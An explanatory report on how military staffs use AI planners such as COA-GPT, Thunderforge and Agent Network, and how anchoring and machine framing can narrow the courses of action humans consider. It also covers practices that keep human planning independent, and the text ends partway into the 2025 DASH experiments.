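# Independent Human Planning in Military Staffs That Use AI Planners

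## How a military staff makes options, and how a machine can frame them

A military staff is the group of officers and senior enlisted soldiers who help a commander understand a situation, think through possible responses and turn the chosen one into orders. Before an operation, its main product is a short list of courses of action, which are candidate plans for accomplishing the mission. The commander picks one, alters one, merges two, or asks the staff for another. Most Western armed forces teach some version of this method, and officers spend years learning it.

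To plan faster, several armed forces have begun to hand parts of the planning method to AI planners, programs that draft, compare or war-game courses of action. The worry is that a commander who chooses among a machine's options has already accepted much of the machine's framing. One proposed safeguard is for people on the staff to keep making rival options, meaning courses of action that differ from the machine's in their main idea and not only in detail. Whether the staff's options really are rivals depends on how the staff makes them and how much of the machine's work has already gone into them.

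### Who does the planning

Planning teams are a small part of a military staff. In *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO means large-scale combat operations), Harrell (2026) counts more than 580 authorised posts in some US Army division staffs, but only nine in the plans cell, which looks beyond the next fight. Another five are in the future operations cell, which prepares the next fight, while a current operations cell controls the one in progress. The plans cell has its own planners for manoeuvre, intelligence, artillery and supply, but has to borrow planners for protection and for command and control.

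Each specialist section of a military staff keeps a running estimate, which is a continuous assessment of its own field. The estimate covers what the force has, what it lacks, and whether it can support current and future operations. The logistics section tracks fuel and trucks, and the intelligence section tracks enemy units and where they were last seen. A handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes staff members tracking the information that matters to their own areas and working out how it affects the courses of action. The staff therefore already has a picture of the situation when a mission arrives.

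### The seven steps

The US Army's planning method is the military decision-making process, and the governing manual is *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). Kuczynski's *Military Decision-Making Process* (2023) compares the method to a crew-served weapon because both take time and training to master. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (June 2026) follows seven closely parallel steps. The American steps are as follows.

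1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above. The staff collects maps and running estimates, works out how much time it has, and sends subordinate units an early warning. By custom it keeps a third of the available time and leaves two thirds to the units below.
2. Mission analysis. The staff reads the order for tasks, both stated and implied. It lists limits, facts, assumptions and risks, and describes what the enemy will probably do. From this come a problem statement, a mission statement (who, what, when, where and why) and the commander's guidance for planning.
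3. Course of action development. Small teams sketch several ways to do the job. NATO encourages originality at this point, to get "the least predictable feasible" options.
4. Course of action analysis, or war-gaming. The staff plays each option through in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, ideally against both the enemy's most likely plan and his most dangerous one.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the options against a list of criteria.
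6. Course of action approval. The staff recommends one and the commander decides.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes the order, sends it out and hands the plan to the people who will run it.

In practice, staffs skip planning steps. Harrell describes divisions in exercises that sketch a plan in one daily meeting and pass it to targeting without a war game. He estimates that a properly manned plans cell needs about two days to complete all the steps, and says that doing so daily for several courses of action is unrealistic. NATO lets a commander ask for a single course of action when the situation demands immediate action. Any tool that shortens the early steps is therefore welcome, but mistakes in those steps also do the most harm. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early errors become more troublesome as planning goes on.

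### The tests a plan must pass

Before a course of action reaches the commander, the staff checks that it is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. The Marines use the same five, which the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* defines in a line each. NATO words its versions as questions, and they come to this:

- Feasible: do the likely time, space and resources allow it, and does it fit the environment?
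- Acceptable: are the probable gains worth the cost in forces, casualties and collateral effects?
- Suitable: does it accomplish the mission and comply with the planning guidance?
- Distinguishable (NATO calls this exclusivity): does it differ enough from the other options to show its own advantages and drawbacks?
- Complete: does it answer when, who, what, why, where and, to a limited extent, how? NATO adds conformity with doctrine, and the Marines ask whether the plan covers all the tasks.

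The staff repairs or drops a plan that fails any of the five tests. The tests are a sensible way to catch bad plans, but most of them compare the plan with something the staff or its software wrote earlier. The staff judges feasibility against the resources in its running estimates, and suitability against the mission statement and guidance. The distinguishability test compares an option only with the other options, so three plans built on one idea can all pass if their routes and timings differ enough. None of the tests will catch a mistake in the mission analysis if the plans are consistent with it.

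Machine framing is the influence an AI planner has by setting the problem, assumptions, options or criteria before humans judge them. The planner can have this influence without anyone openly granting it.

### Five places to set a frame: a river crossing

In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades to seize a river crossing by dawn in two days so that the division's tanks can cross and continue east. A highway bridge crosses the river in a small town. Eight kilometres downstream, the river bends past low wooded banks where engineers could lay a floating bridge. The brigade's AI planner has processed the order, the map and the intelligence reports and returned an analysis with three courses of action.

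The planner can first frame the options in the problem statement. Division asked for a crossing, but the planner's draft reads "seize the highway bridge intact". A tired human captain might well have written the same, since the bridge is the obvious crossing, and nobody in the room notices that the choice of crossing has already been made and the bend in the river is no longer being considered.

The draft then lists two assumptions: the enemy will leave the bridge standing because he needs it for his own withdrawal, and the engineers' bridging company cannot arrive before the third day. Under NATO's rule, an assumption must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue, and must never assume away a critical problem such as an enemy capability. The assumption about the bridge looks shaky under that rule because the enemy has explosives. The assumption about the engineers is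 less obviously a problem but may do more damage. If it rests on last week's logistics estimate and the trucks could arrive tomorrow night, the staff will wrongly rule out a floating bridge because of outdated data, before anyone has sketched that option.

The enemy picture matters because the staff uses it in the war game. The draft lists a battalion defending the town as the enemy's most likely action, and an armoured reserve counterattacking from the north within ninety minutes as the most dangerous. The staff tests its options against those two actions, but never against an enemy who gives up the town, lets the brigade crowd onto the far bank, and then shells the only bridge behind it.

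The option set is the most visible of the five. The planner offers an attack straight through the town, a wider approach from the north, and a helicopter landing beyond the bridge with a ground column to link up. These differ enough in route, risk and tempo to pass as distinguishable, but all three target the bridge. A feint in the town with the real crossing at the bend would be a rival option. Its absence is hard to notice because three worked-up plans look like a complete set. The commander may order a new course of action at the decision briefing, but he must first suspect that one is missing.

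Finally, an AI planner can influence the choice between options by proposing the criteria for comparing them, which NATO has the commander set before the staff develops its options. Suppose somebody does draw the crossing at the bend, and the staff ranks it against the northern approach, giving 1 to the better plan and 2 to the worse on each criterion, with the lowest total winning. The northern approach is better on speed and simplicity, and the bend is better on casualties. If speed counts three times, the northern approach scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 and the bend scores 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. If simplicity is replaced by how well the crossing survives shelling, where the bend is better, and all criteria count equally, the northern approach scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the bend scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the recommendation changes even though the plans are the same.

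Staffs have trouble with this arithmetic even without software. In worked tables by Schropfer (2016), a US Army captain, two courses of action tie at 3 points but score 5 and 4 when the least important criterion counts double. Another pair scores 7 and 5 before weighting and ties at 18 after it. In April 2016, the Army corrected errors in its manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) on how to weight evaluation criteria.

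Staffs also tend to favour measures that are easy to count. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls the American body count in Vietnam, which became the measure of progress in a war where ground held meant little. Units inflated it, and by Douglas Kinnard's later account only 2 per cent of American commanders thought it an effective measure. People chose this measure without AI, so the case illustrates the habit but is not evidence about AI planners. Still, a planner that scores options by simulation will most readily produce criteria that a simulation can count, such as hours and losses.

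Framing can happen at all five places without a machine. A commander's guidance deliberately frames the options, and NATO tells commanders to describe in broad terms the courses of action they want to see. But that frame belongs to the commander, whom the staff can question. An AI planner's frame comes already written, possibly at all five places at once, and the staff can copy its wording into their slides without noting where it came from.

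### Anchoring and automation bias

Two biases help a frame persist. Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgments. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, counts delegating too much thinking to a machine as automation bias, and stresses that the bias can continue despite contradictory evidence.

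People often confuse automation bias with anchoring. In the river example, the planner's draft puts the enemy reserve ninety minutes from the bridge. Automation bias leads one intelligence officer to copy the figure into her estimate, although a drone report from that morning shows the reserve much closer. Another officer doubts the figure, checks the roads and the drone report, and lowers it to seventy minutes. He would have said forty if he had started from the map and the report alone, so his estimate is anchored to the planner's figure despite his checks. A rule that staff officers must verify machine output would probably have helped the first officer but done little for the second, who needed to make his estimate before he saw the planner's. Experiments would have to show how strong anchoring is and whether changing the order of work weakens it.

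Kahn's larger argument is that putting a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but she also gives a case where deferring to the machine is right. On US aircraft carriers, pilots of the F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably than they would and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Relying on a machine is therefore not always a mistake. The comparison is limited, though, because catapult launches happen repeatedly under similar conditions, which lets the Navy find out how good the computer is, and nobody has a similar record for opposed river crossings.

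### Four practices and what each is for

The proposals for preserving human options consist of four practices. Each catches different problems, and a staff that adopts one may wrongly think it has the benefits of the others.

Planning first means that the staff records its own options before it sees the machine's, so that it does not anchor on the machine's set. This takes time but few extra people. Recording the options matters because an officer who has only thought of one can talk himself out of it once he sees the machine's tidy plans. Planning first does not counter the influence of a problem statement that the machine has already drafted.

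A parallel cell is a group that plans the same mission at the same time without access to the machine's output. It is meant to find whole options that the machine left out. If it starts from division's order and not from the machine's analysis of that order, it can also expose a wrong problem statement or a bad assumption. A plans cell of nine, however, has few people to spare for one. Harrell's account of exercises gives some support for using fresh teams, because when one cell hands its plan to another, the newcomers ask questions and find refinements that the original planners miss "after days of admiring the same problem". These newcomers only review a finished plan, though, whereas a parallel cell makes its own.

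A red cell, or red team, plays the enemy or challenges its own side's plan. It looks for estimates of the enemy that are too optimistic and assumptions that hold only if the enemy cooperates. In the river example, an officer playing the enemy commander blows up the bridge on his first turn. An ordinary war game already has an opposing player, but if that player must follow the two enemy plans in the machine's draft, he can't try anything the machine left out. A red cell doesn't have to propose an alternative, so it may show that all three options fail and leave the commander without a plan.

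A devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. The role is meant to challenge agreement that came too easily and to bring out doubts that junior officers keep to themselves. In the river example, an advocate would ask why the brigade wants the bridge at all. Researchers disagree about whether people take an assigned objection as seriously as a sincere one.

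Software can do some of this work too. Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division write in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that their executive officer had an AI tool generate awkward questions before a planning meeting, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaches thirty minutes early. They found this one of the most underrated uses of AI in their exercise. It works best on a plan that people made. If the same system assesses the enemy and plays the red cell, it may well overlook the same thing in both roles.

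### Three grades of independence

Independence is the degree to which people formed an option without the machine's options, assumptions or picture of the situation. It has three grades, and each includes the one before.

At the lowest grade of independence, the planners have not seen the machine's three courses of action, but they work from a mission analysis that it drafted. At the next grade, they also go back to the order from above and write their own problem statement, assumptions and criteria, but they still rely on the machine's account of where the enemy is and what he can do. At the highest grade, they also build their own account of the situation from reports, patrols, maps and conversations that the machine has not sorted or summarised.

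In the river example, a team with the lowest grade gets a clean map and the slide that reads "seize the highway bridge intact; no bridging before day three". Its members are conscientious and have seen none of the machine's plans, and they draw three attacks on the bridge. The chief of staff sees that these match the planner's three and takes the match as confirmation. But both sets came from the same slide, so their agreement is very little evidence that the bridge is the right target. A team with the middle grade recovers the bend as a possible crossing and asks the engineers about their trucks, but it may still plan to cross in front of the enemy reserve if the machine's map has the reserve in the wrong place. Only a team that has gone back to the reports has a chance of noticing the error.

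During its exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the brigade of the 101st Airborne produced three full brigade orders in about twenty-three hours each. One AI tool extracted tasks, constraints, command relationships and deadlines from the division's order, and another produced a structured draft of the mission analysis. The plans officer then worked out the courses of action over a map with the commander and the operations officer. The officers regard this as the right division of labour and as the most important finding of the exercise. They had not asked a machine for options, so their own were independent in that sense, but they were based on an analysis that software had first drafted.

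In between, the section chiefs checked the machine's draft and found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented names for control measures, and time and distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. An hour's error in the enemy reserve's march would decide the fight at the river. All of these errors were visible in the draft, so a specialist could check them against the original order. An implied task that the tool failed to extract, or an assumption that seemed too natural to question, is much harder to notice. The officers don't describe doing their own mission analysis from scratch to compare with the machine's, so nobody can say how much the draft influenced the concepts on the map.

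Running estimates make the higher grades even harder to reach. If software updates the intelligence and logistics estimates every day, the staff has already absorbed its picture of the situation when the mission arrives, and no rule about who plans first can undo that. To reach the highest grade, a team would have to read raw reports in the volumes that the software was bought to handle. A planning cell of nine people could do this only in part, perhaps for the two or three facts the plan depends on most, such as the position of the reserve and the arrival of the bridging trucks.

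Independence also has limits as a goal. A fully independent team can still be wrong, and a team that ignores a correct enemy picture to preserve its independence harms its own side. Officers who went to the same schools share frames, and NATO's test of completeness requires an option to conform to doctrine, so a human cell may reproduce the obvious plan without any influence from a machine. The grades measure only how much a human option can reveal about errors in the machine's work. An option made from the machine's own analysis can reveal a missing manoeuvre but can hardly reveal that the analysis was wrong.

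## Where AI planners enter staff work: COA-GPT, Thunderforge and Space Command

How much room a staff has to consider rival options depends largely on what its people have written down before they see the AI planner's first output. In the past few years, American laboratories and headquarters have tried several arrangements, which differ at least as much in the order of work as in the software.

### COA-GPT: a paragraph in, a plan out

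COA-GPT is an experimental AI planner from the US Army Research Laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are large language models. Such models produce text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. The researchers put military knowledge into the prompt rather than retraining the models on military material.

The prompt opens with fixed instructions that tell the model to act as a commander's assistant and give every friendly unit an order. Each order must either move the unit to a point, fighting whatever appears on the way, or have it engage a particular enemy unit. A few lines of doctrine follow, listing six forms of manoeuvre (including envelopment and penetration), four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. They give little beyond the names and no advice on when one form is better than another.

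The instructions also require the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable. These are four of the staff's own five tests, so the model writes both the plan and the argument that it passes them. The fifth test, completeness, is reduced to checking that every unit has an order.

The user then adds the mission, a description of the terrain, a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position, and any planning assumptions the staff has made. Some versions also take a map image. Within seconds the model returns options, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch on the map. The commander picks one and types corrections, the model redraws it, and they repeat this until he approves. The program simulates the plan and reports losses and a score only after he approves it.

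The person who typed the mission is therefore the first to see the options, and may have written only one paragraph by then. The method doesn't require that person to make their own plan. The paragraph can still rule out many options. In the laboratory's test, the mission text told the force to cross a river "via multiple bridges", so its writers had ruled out crossing anywhere else before the model generated anything.

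Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy seventeen enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's standard software controlled the enemy, which held fixed positions at the crossings while its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan gained 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge.

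Under this scoring, if all sixteen units cross, a plan that destroys twelve enemy units and loses ten scores 160 + 120 − 100 = 180. A plan that destroys four and loses two also scores 160 + 40 − 20 = 180, although many commanders would strongly prefer one of these plans to the other.

For each version of the program, the researchers generated five plans and ran each one ten times. Even without human corrections, the text-only version scored better on average than earlier programs that had learned the same scenario by trial and error, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. Corrections raised the scores further. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, whose results varied more. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. The researchers suggest this is because it gave each unit one order at the start and could not adjust afterwards.

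The human expert played the game live with a mouse and keyboard over fifteen trials instead of writing a plan. The 3.4 per cent is therefore the gap between a fixed set of orders and continuous control, and it can't show whether the program's options were better or worse than a staff's. The test prompt also asked for a single option, although the method offers the commander several.

Every plan received the same scripted human corrections. The first told both friendly aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The second sent the scouts to the northern bridge and split all other units except the aviation into two groups to attack the enemy's two artillery units. The second correction is nearly a whole course of action written by a person. Scores became less variable after the corrections, as one would expect when five different plans receive the same main idea. The gain attributed to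 feedback may therefore come partly from adding a decent human plan late in the process.

The models date from late 2023 and newer ones are far more capable, so the scores are out of date. The order of work matters more here, and the Army has since changed it somewhat. In July 2026, COA-GPT was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes leaders at several levels of command drawing on a shared map to show their intent to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. A commander who draws an axis of attack commits himself to more than one who types an objective, and the drawing records his idea before the machine answers. If he only circles the objective, the order of work is the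 same as in 2024.

The laboratory claims that the software can cut planning from days or hours to seconds. It made this claim during the exercise and gave no measurements. It also plans to study how such tools change the duties of planning staffs and which mental skills planners will need, so the Army is testing the tool before it knows how it affects the people who work with it.

### Thunderforge: drafts for the large headquarters

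COA-GPT plans a fight between a few dozen units, while Thunderforge is for the American headquarters that plan for whole regions of the world. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, chose Scale AI to build a prototype with Anduril and Microsoft. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to get it first, to help them develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre, and make strategic assessments.

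DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* lists what the military wanted the software to do: summarise large volumes of planning information and find patterns in it; draft operations plans, concept plans and orders; war-game courses of action automatically; and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. The list does not mention devising courses of action, but a draft concept plan already contains one. A headquarters that used every function would have AI-generated text at the start of mission analysis and again in the war game, the comparison and the order.

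Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* predicts that language models will extract key details from masses of reports and draft documents for staff officers to review. This would be useful, because staff officers spend hundreds of hours pulling data out of old, incompatible systems, and software that did it would leave them more time to think. They might not use that time to develop their own options, however. Scale AI's *Thunderforge* promises that the workflows will be "always under human oversight", but a staff could meet that standard by only correcting drafts.

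Scale AI's later plans go further. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes a "planning multiverse" in which agents will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test assumptions and validate courses of action. It proposes moving the human from "in the loop", usually taken to mean approving each step, to "on the loop", which means supervising and stepping in when necessary. Tadross and Jonker both work for Scale AI, and the multiverse is a design goal. If the simulations run overnight, a staff could write down its own options in the evening without losing time.

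The best-known figure for Thunderforge comes from Scale AI. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company's sponsored page advertising an e-book, claims that AI agents cut strategic and operational planning time by 36 per cent. *Media Monitor* (2026), a short news item relaying Breaking Defense, reports more narrowly that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. It attributes the result to an unnamed "leading defense research organization" and does not give the number of teams or explain who judged quality. The item also promotes the same e-book, so the two figures probably share one origin.

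The narrower version implies a much smaller saving. If mission analysis takes eight hours of a two-day planning effort, cutting it by 36 per cent saves just under three hours, or 6 per cent of the whole. The saving also comes at the step where the staff settles the problem statement and the assumptions. A test of speed and quality would not show whether the assisted teams all arrived at the same problem statement, which a commander worried about AI framing the problem would want to know.

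### Space Command: guidance first, then the machine

US Space Command, which runs military operations in space, brought more than 70 leaders to Colorado Springs from 18 to 21 November 2025. They used AI tools to work on the command's 2026 campaign order. Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*, reports that every directorate and component received five campaign objectives and command guidance. Teams gathered the doctrine, manuals and procedures for the tools to draw on. The tools then generated material and staff members verified it, an approach the program analyst Genna Ibsen called "AI generated, human curated".

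People had therefore set the goals, written the guidance and chosen the documents before any output appeared. They had also given each of the four teams its own "lens". One team treated Space Command as supporting other commands, and another as the command that others support. The third worked on cooperation with allies, and the fourth on joint work between space, cyber and special operations forces. Each team had to produce a tentative concept of operations and a scheme of manoeuvre.

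This is the only workflow here in which people varied the frame on purpose. An option that assumes other commands support Space Command is likely to differ in its main idea from one that assumes Space Command supports them. Colonel John Gibson, of the command's future operations division, said the aim was "a high number of options with different perspectives", and that the supported-command team produced the most. He gave no count and did not describe how much the options within a team differed, which matters because a language model can easily produce twenty variations on one idea.

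The teams had three tools available and switched from one to another on the second day. Switching let them compare outputs and prompting styles, and it could reveal an error specific to one tool. It was less likely to reveal an error in the documents that people had collected for all three tools. By the second day, each team had also read a day's worth of machine answers, so its members could no longer bring a fresh opinion to the second tool.

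Curating can catch false statements, but it is a poor way to find an option that no tool generated. No team at the summit planned for the same objectives without AI. More than 70 people attended and the order was meant for the following year, so Space Command could probably have spared five people for two days to do this.

### Agent Network: options without a request

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, set up seven "pace-setting" AI projects. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Agent Network launched in June, with Pacific, Southern and European Commands as partners and contractors including Palantir and the smaller firm Lumbra.

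Agent Network works from a continuous stream of data, while the other systems run on request. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that constantly scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department stresses that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are to recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and predictive targeting, while people supervise.

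A targeting option is usually much smaller than a course of action, and a commander with only seconds to act on a fleeting target would not get three staff plans anyway. Without the machine's suggestion, he may well have none. The difficulty comes if the same arrangement spreads to campaign planning, as the January description allows. The seven-step method begins when a mission arrives, so the staff has time to think before anyone proposes a plan. Agents that scan all day remove that time, because their options can arrive before the commander has identified a problem.

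Palantir's demonstrations show how this might look, though they feature the company's existing software, not Agent Network. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, citing Wired, describes one in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity. The analyst asks what unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. When the analyst asks for courses of action, the chatbot offers several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, and the analyst sends them to a commander for approval. The demonstrations used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon has since labelled a supply-chain risk.

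The analyst's questions may be the only human writing in the chain before the commander sees anything. The options also depend on the chatbot's guess about the unit. The analyst can send a drone to check that guess, which would be the most valuable step in the sequence. The options NDTV lists do not include leaving the battalion alone and watching it.

A defence intelligence security official, who does not work on Agent Network, told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026) that tracking the performance of every AI agent is a major challenge. The official thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. If so, a staff officer who doubts an assumption in an option may struggle to find out which agent introduced it and from what report.

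### Fort Polk: the plan first, then the typing

The brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that trained at Fort Polk brought AI into the process much later, at least as far as options were concerned, because its officers worked those out by hand. According to the Modern War Institute account, in the twelfth hour of planning the plans officer put on a headset and talked through the operation for about twenty minutes, from terrain and routes to the branches of the plan, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order in the Army's format.

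The brigade made the transcript to save typing, but it also recorded what the humans intended before the machine wrote its version of the plan. Staffs need such a record if humans are to plan first. If the draft order moved a phase line or changed the main effort, an officer could find the change by checking the order against the transcript. Later, when the plan changed, the tools updated timelines and orders, work that otherwise takes much of a staff's energy.

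In mission analysis, by contrast, the staff began from a draft written by software. An AI reading of the division's order had already helped the brigade send its battalions a complete warning order within an hour. In their account, the three officers write that a staff with a structured draft behaves "fundamentally differently" from one facing empty paragraphs. They mean this as praise, and a draft probably does make a staff faster. But anchoring is most likely when a staff corrects a draft under a deadline.

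They recommend that units forbid AI from writing the commander's intent or the decisive operation without explicit human validation, and that units put these limits in writing before they are under pressure. They also want staffs to rehearse planning without the tools. They were reporting on their own brigade, in an unclassified exercise with good connectivity and no comparison unit, so their account shows that the arrangement can work on a twenty-four-hour timeline but can't show that it improved the plans.

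### Where a staff could still plan first

The workflows leave very different amounts of human writing in place before the machine's first options appear.

| Workflow | What people have written by then | Who sees the options first | Could the staff plan first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, 2024 | A mission paragraph, terrain, unit positions, perhaps assumptions | The person at the keyboard | Yes, but the method doesn't ask for it |
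| Thunderforge | Orders and reports; public accounts mention no human options | Staff officers reviewing drafts | Yes, especially for plans made in peacetime |
| Space Command summit | Objectives, guidance, lenses and a set of documents | The four teams | Yes, easily |
| Fort Polk rotation | The whole concept, spoken over a map | The options were the staff's own | It did for options, not for mission analysis |
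| Agent Network | Possibly nothing about the particular event | An analyst or the commander | Rarely, for fast targeting |

Whether a staff can practically plan on its own depends largely on how much time it has. COA-GPT answers in seconds, so an hour spent on the staff's own options uses up most of the time the Army bought the tool to save, and a commander under pressure will notice. A few days of unaided planning add little to a regional war plan, which Tadross and Jonker complain takes two years to write. The largest headquarters can therefore protect independent planning most easily and have the least excuse for skipping it.

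Some designers want to drop the sequence altogether. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) favours an "Adaptive Staff Model", in which AI agents and people exchange feedback continuously and planning never finishes. The model keeps humans involved throughout and suits a situation that changes hourly. But after the first few rounds, nobody can tell which ideas the staff had before seeing the AI's, and new options will build on the old ones. A staff using this model would need to periodically remove a few officers from the exchange and have them plan afresh from the order.

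The most automated of these designs is a South Korean proposal, not a working system. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose automating planning from mission analysis through to the choice of a course of action, partly because armies are shrinking while their areas of operation grow. They warn that imprecise analysis of terrain and enemy leads to wrong forecasts of enemy action, and so to flawed plans. If the whole process were automated, there would be no human estimate to reveal the error.

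Staffs can keep a separate human analysis, but it takes many people. In an experiment described in Small Wars Journal (2026), fourteen students did mission analysis largely by hand, from the base order to their own problem and mission statements, while two students built AI agents to do the same work. The experiment tested whether AI could speed up the analysis, but the human group was set up like a parallel cell, and a commander could compare the two problem statements and ask why they differ. The human analysis took more people than a US division has in its whole plans cell.

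### Is writing the options the right job for a machine?

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, give the fullest argument for using AI as an "option generator". They oppose letting AI make military decisions because people defer to computers, lose skills they no longer practise, and can blame the machine when something goes wrong. They think an option generator avoids these dangers while still using computers' ability to process a great deal of information quickly.

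Their argument starts with the effects of stress on soldiers under fire, who get tunnel vision, believe they have only two choices when other actions are open, and freeze when they receive too much information. They cite research on the killings at Haditha, Iraq, in 2005, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians after a bomb had killed one of their own. The Marines missed visual cues about a civilian car, including that it rode too high to be carrying weapons and explosives. A system that detected the absence of a heavy load, without recommending anything, might have helped. A system that kept several options in view could similarly help soldiers see that they have more than two choices.

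They add that such a system must never offer only one course of action. They argue that people would treat a single option as authoritative and defer to it as fully as before. The 2024 test of COA-GPT would have broken this rule because it requested only one plan, although COA-GPT's standard method would not.

An essay from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that an AI agent in a planning cell could reduce groupthink and favour-chasing and open new avenues of approach. This is plausible, since an AI agent does not depend on superiors for promotion.

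But whoever sets the options has already shaped the choice. Three options that share one mistake may strengthen the false choice that French and Lindsay want to break. Scale AI claims in a white paper that agentic systems "deliver every option", but no system can do that for a real operation. It delivers the few that its data, instructions and criteria favour, and doesn't show what it left out.

French and Lindsay's evidence supports this reply. In a flight simulator study they describe, people with an automated aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems that the aid had failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97 per cent. In a 1992 NASA simulator study, an automatic checklist suggested shutting down one engine although the traditional instruments indicated more severe damage to the other. Three quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down the suggested engine, compared with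 one quarter of those with a paper list. All the crews could read the instruments, but those with the automatic checklist discussed much less information before acting. Cockpits differ from planning rooms, and these crews got a single suggestion, so the results don't settle how a menu of three would affect planners. They do suggest that people stop looking for what the machine leaves out, which would include missing options.

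The case for using AI to generate options is strongest for a patrol with seconds to act, the setting of most of French and Lindsay's examples. It is weaker for a staff with a day or a year, which could have produced options itself. Some of what French and Lindsay recommend, such as flagging bad logic, challenging assumptions and exposing blind spots, is criticism rather than option-writing. The Fort Polk executive officer used AI this way when he had it write awkward questions about a human plan, a practice that leaves the staff to write its own options.

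French and Lindsay also argue that skills fade without practice, and that handing over even part of military decision-making reduces people's ability to do it. They cite the US Naval Academy, which dropped celestial navigation and later brought it back because sailors needed a backup if electronic navigation failed and a way to notice when it was wrong. Inventing courses of action is part of military decision-making, so by their reasoning, a staff that only ever chose from AI-generated options would gradually become worse at judging them.

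## The Nellis tests of 2025: machine plans against human plans

In an experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025, the US Air Force rated 97 per cent of the best AI planner's plans viable, compared with only 48 per cent of the plans that people made. A viable plan was one that could work within the limits of time, fuel, forces and tactics. This is probably the strongest published evidence against relying on people for alternative plans, because a staff has less reason to keep writing its own plans if many of them fail, as these figures suggest they might.

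### Who took part and what they had to solve

The experiment was the third in a series called DASH, or Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, an Air Force unit also known as the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, hosts the series in an unclassified office in Las Vegas. The squadron runs it with help from the Air Force Research Laboratory and the team behind the Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect the operations of the Air and Space Forces.

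The human participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. They plan in minutes, so a DASH course of action covers one strike or one rescue, whereas a division staff plans for days. An Air Force model divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each 2025 event tested one of them.

| Event | Decision the software had to support | Software teams | Human crews |
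|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the map | Four companies, one Air Force team | US and Canadian |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Which available weapon system is best for a target | Six companies, one Air Force team | US |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Which sequence of actions achieves the commander's intent | Six companies, one Air Force team | US, Canadian and British |

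In the routine described by DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first run a scenario with the tools from their home stations as a baseline. The software teams watch, then spend two weeks writing tools and trying them in similar scenarios while the battle managers tell them what needs fixing. The battle managers also get two weeks of practice on unfamiliar problems, so some of the improvement in the runs with software may come from learning. Comparing them with a second crew that practised for two weeks without the tools would show how much.

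The squadron hosts the event, fields one of the competing software teams and analyses the results itself. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, told DefenseScoop that he wanted to give senior leaders objective proof "that the process was better". The event is therefore not an independent test, though it is a reasonable way to find out what to buy.

### DASH-1 and DASH-2: faster, with about as many errors

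The early results were mostly about speed. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that crews using the DASH-1 tools decided seven times faster on average than they had unaided. The software also produced three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were on a par with human ones. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the 505th Command and Control Wing, and her releases are the main official record of the series.

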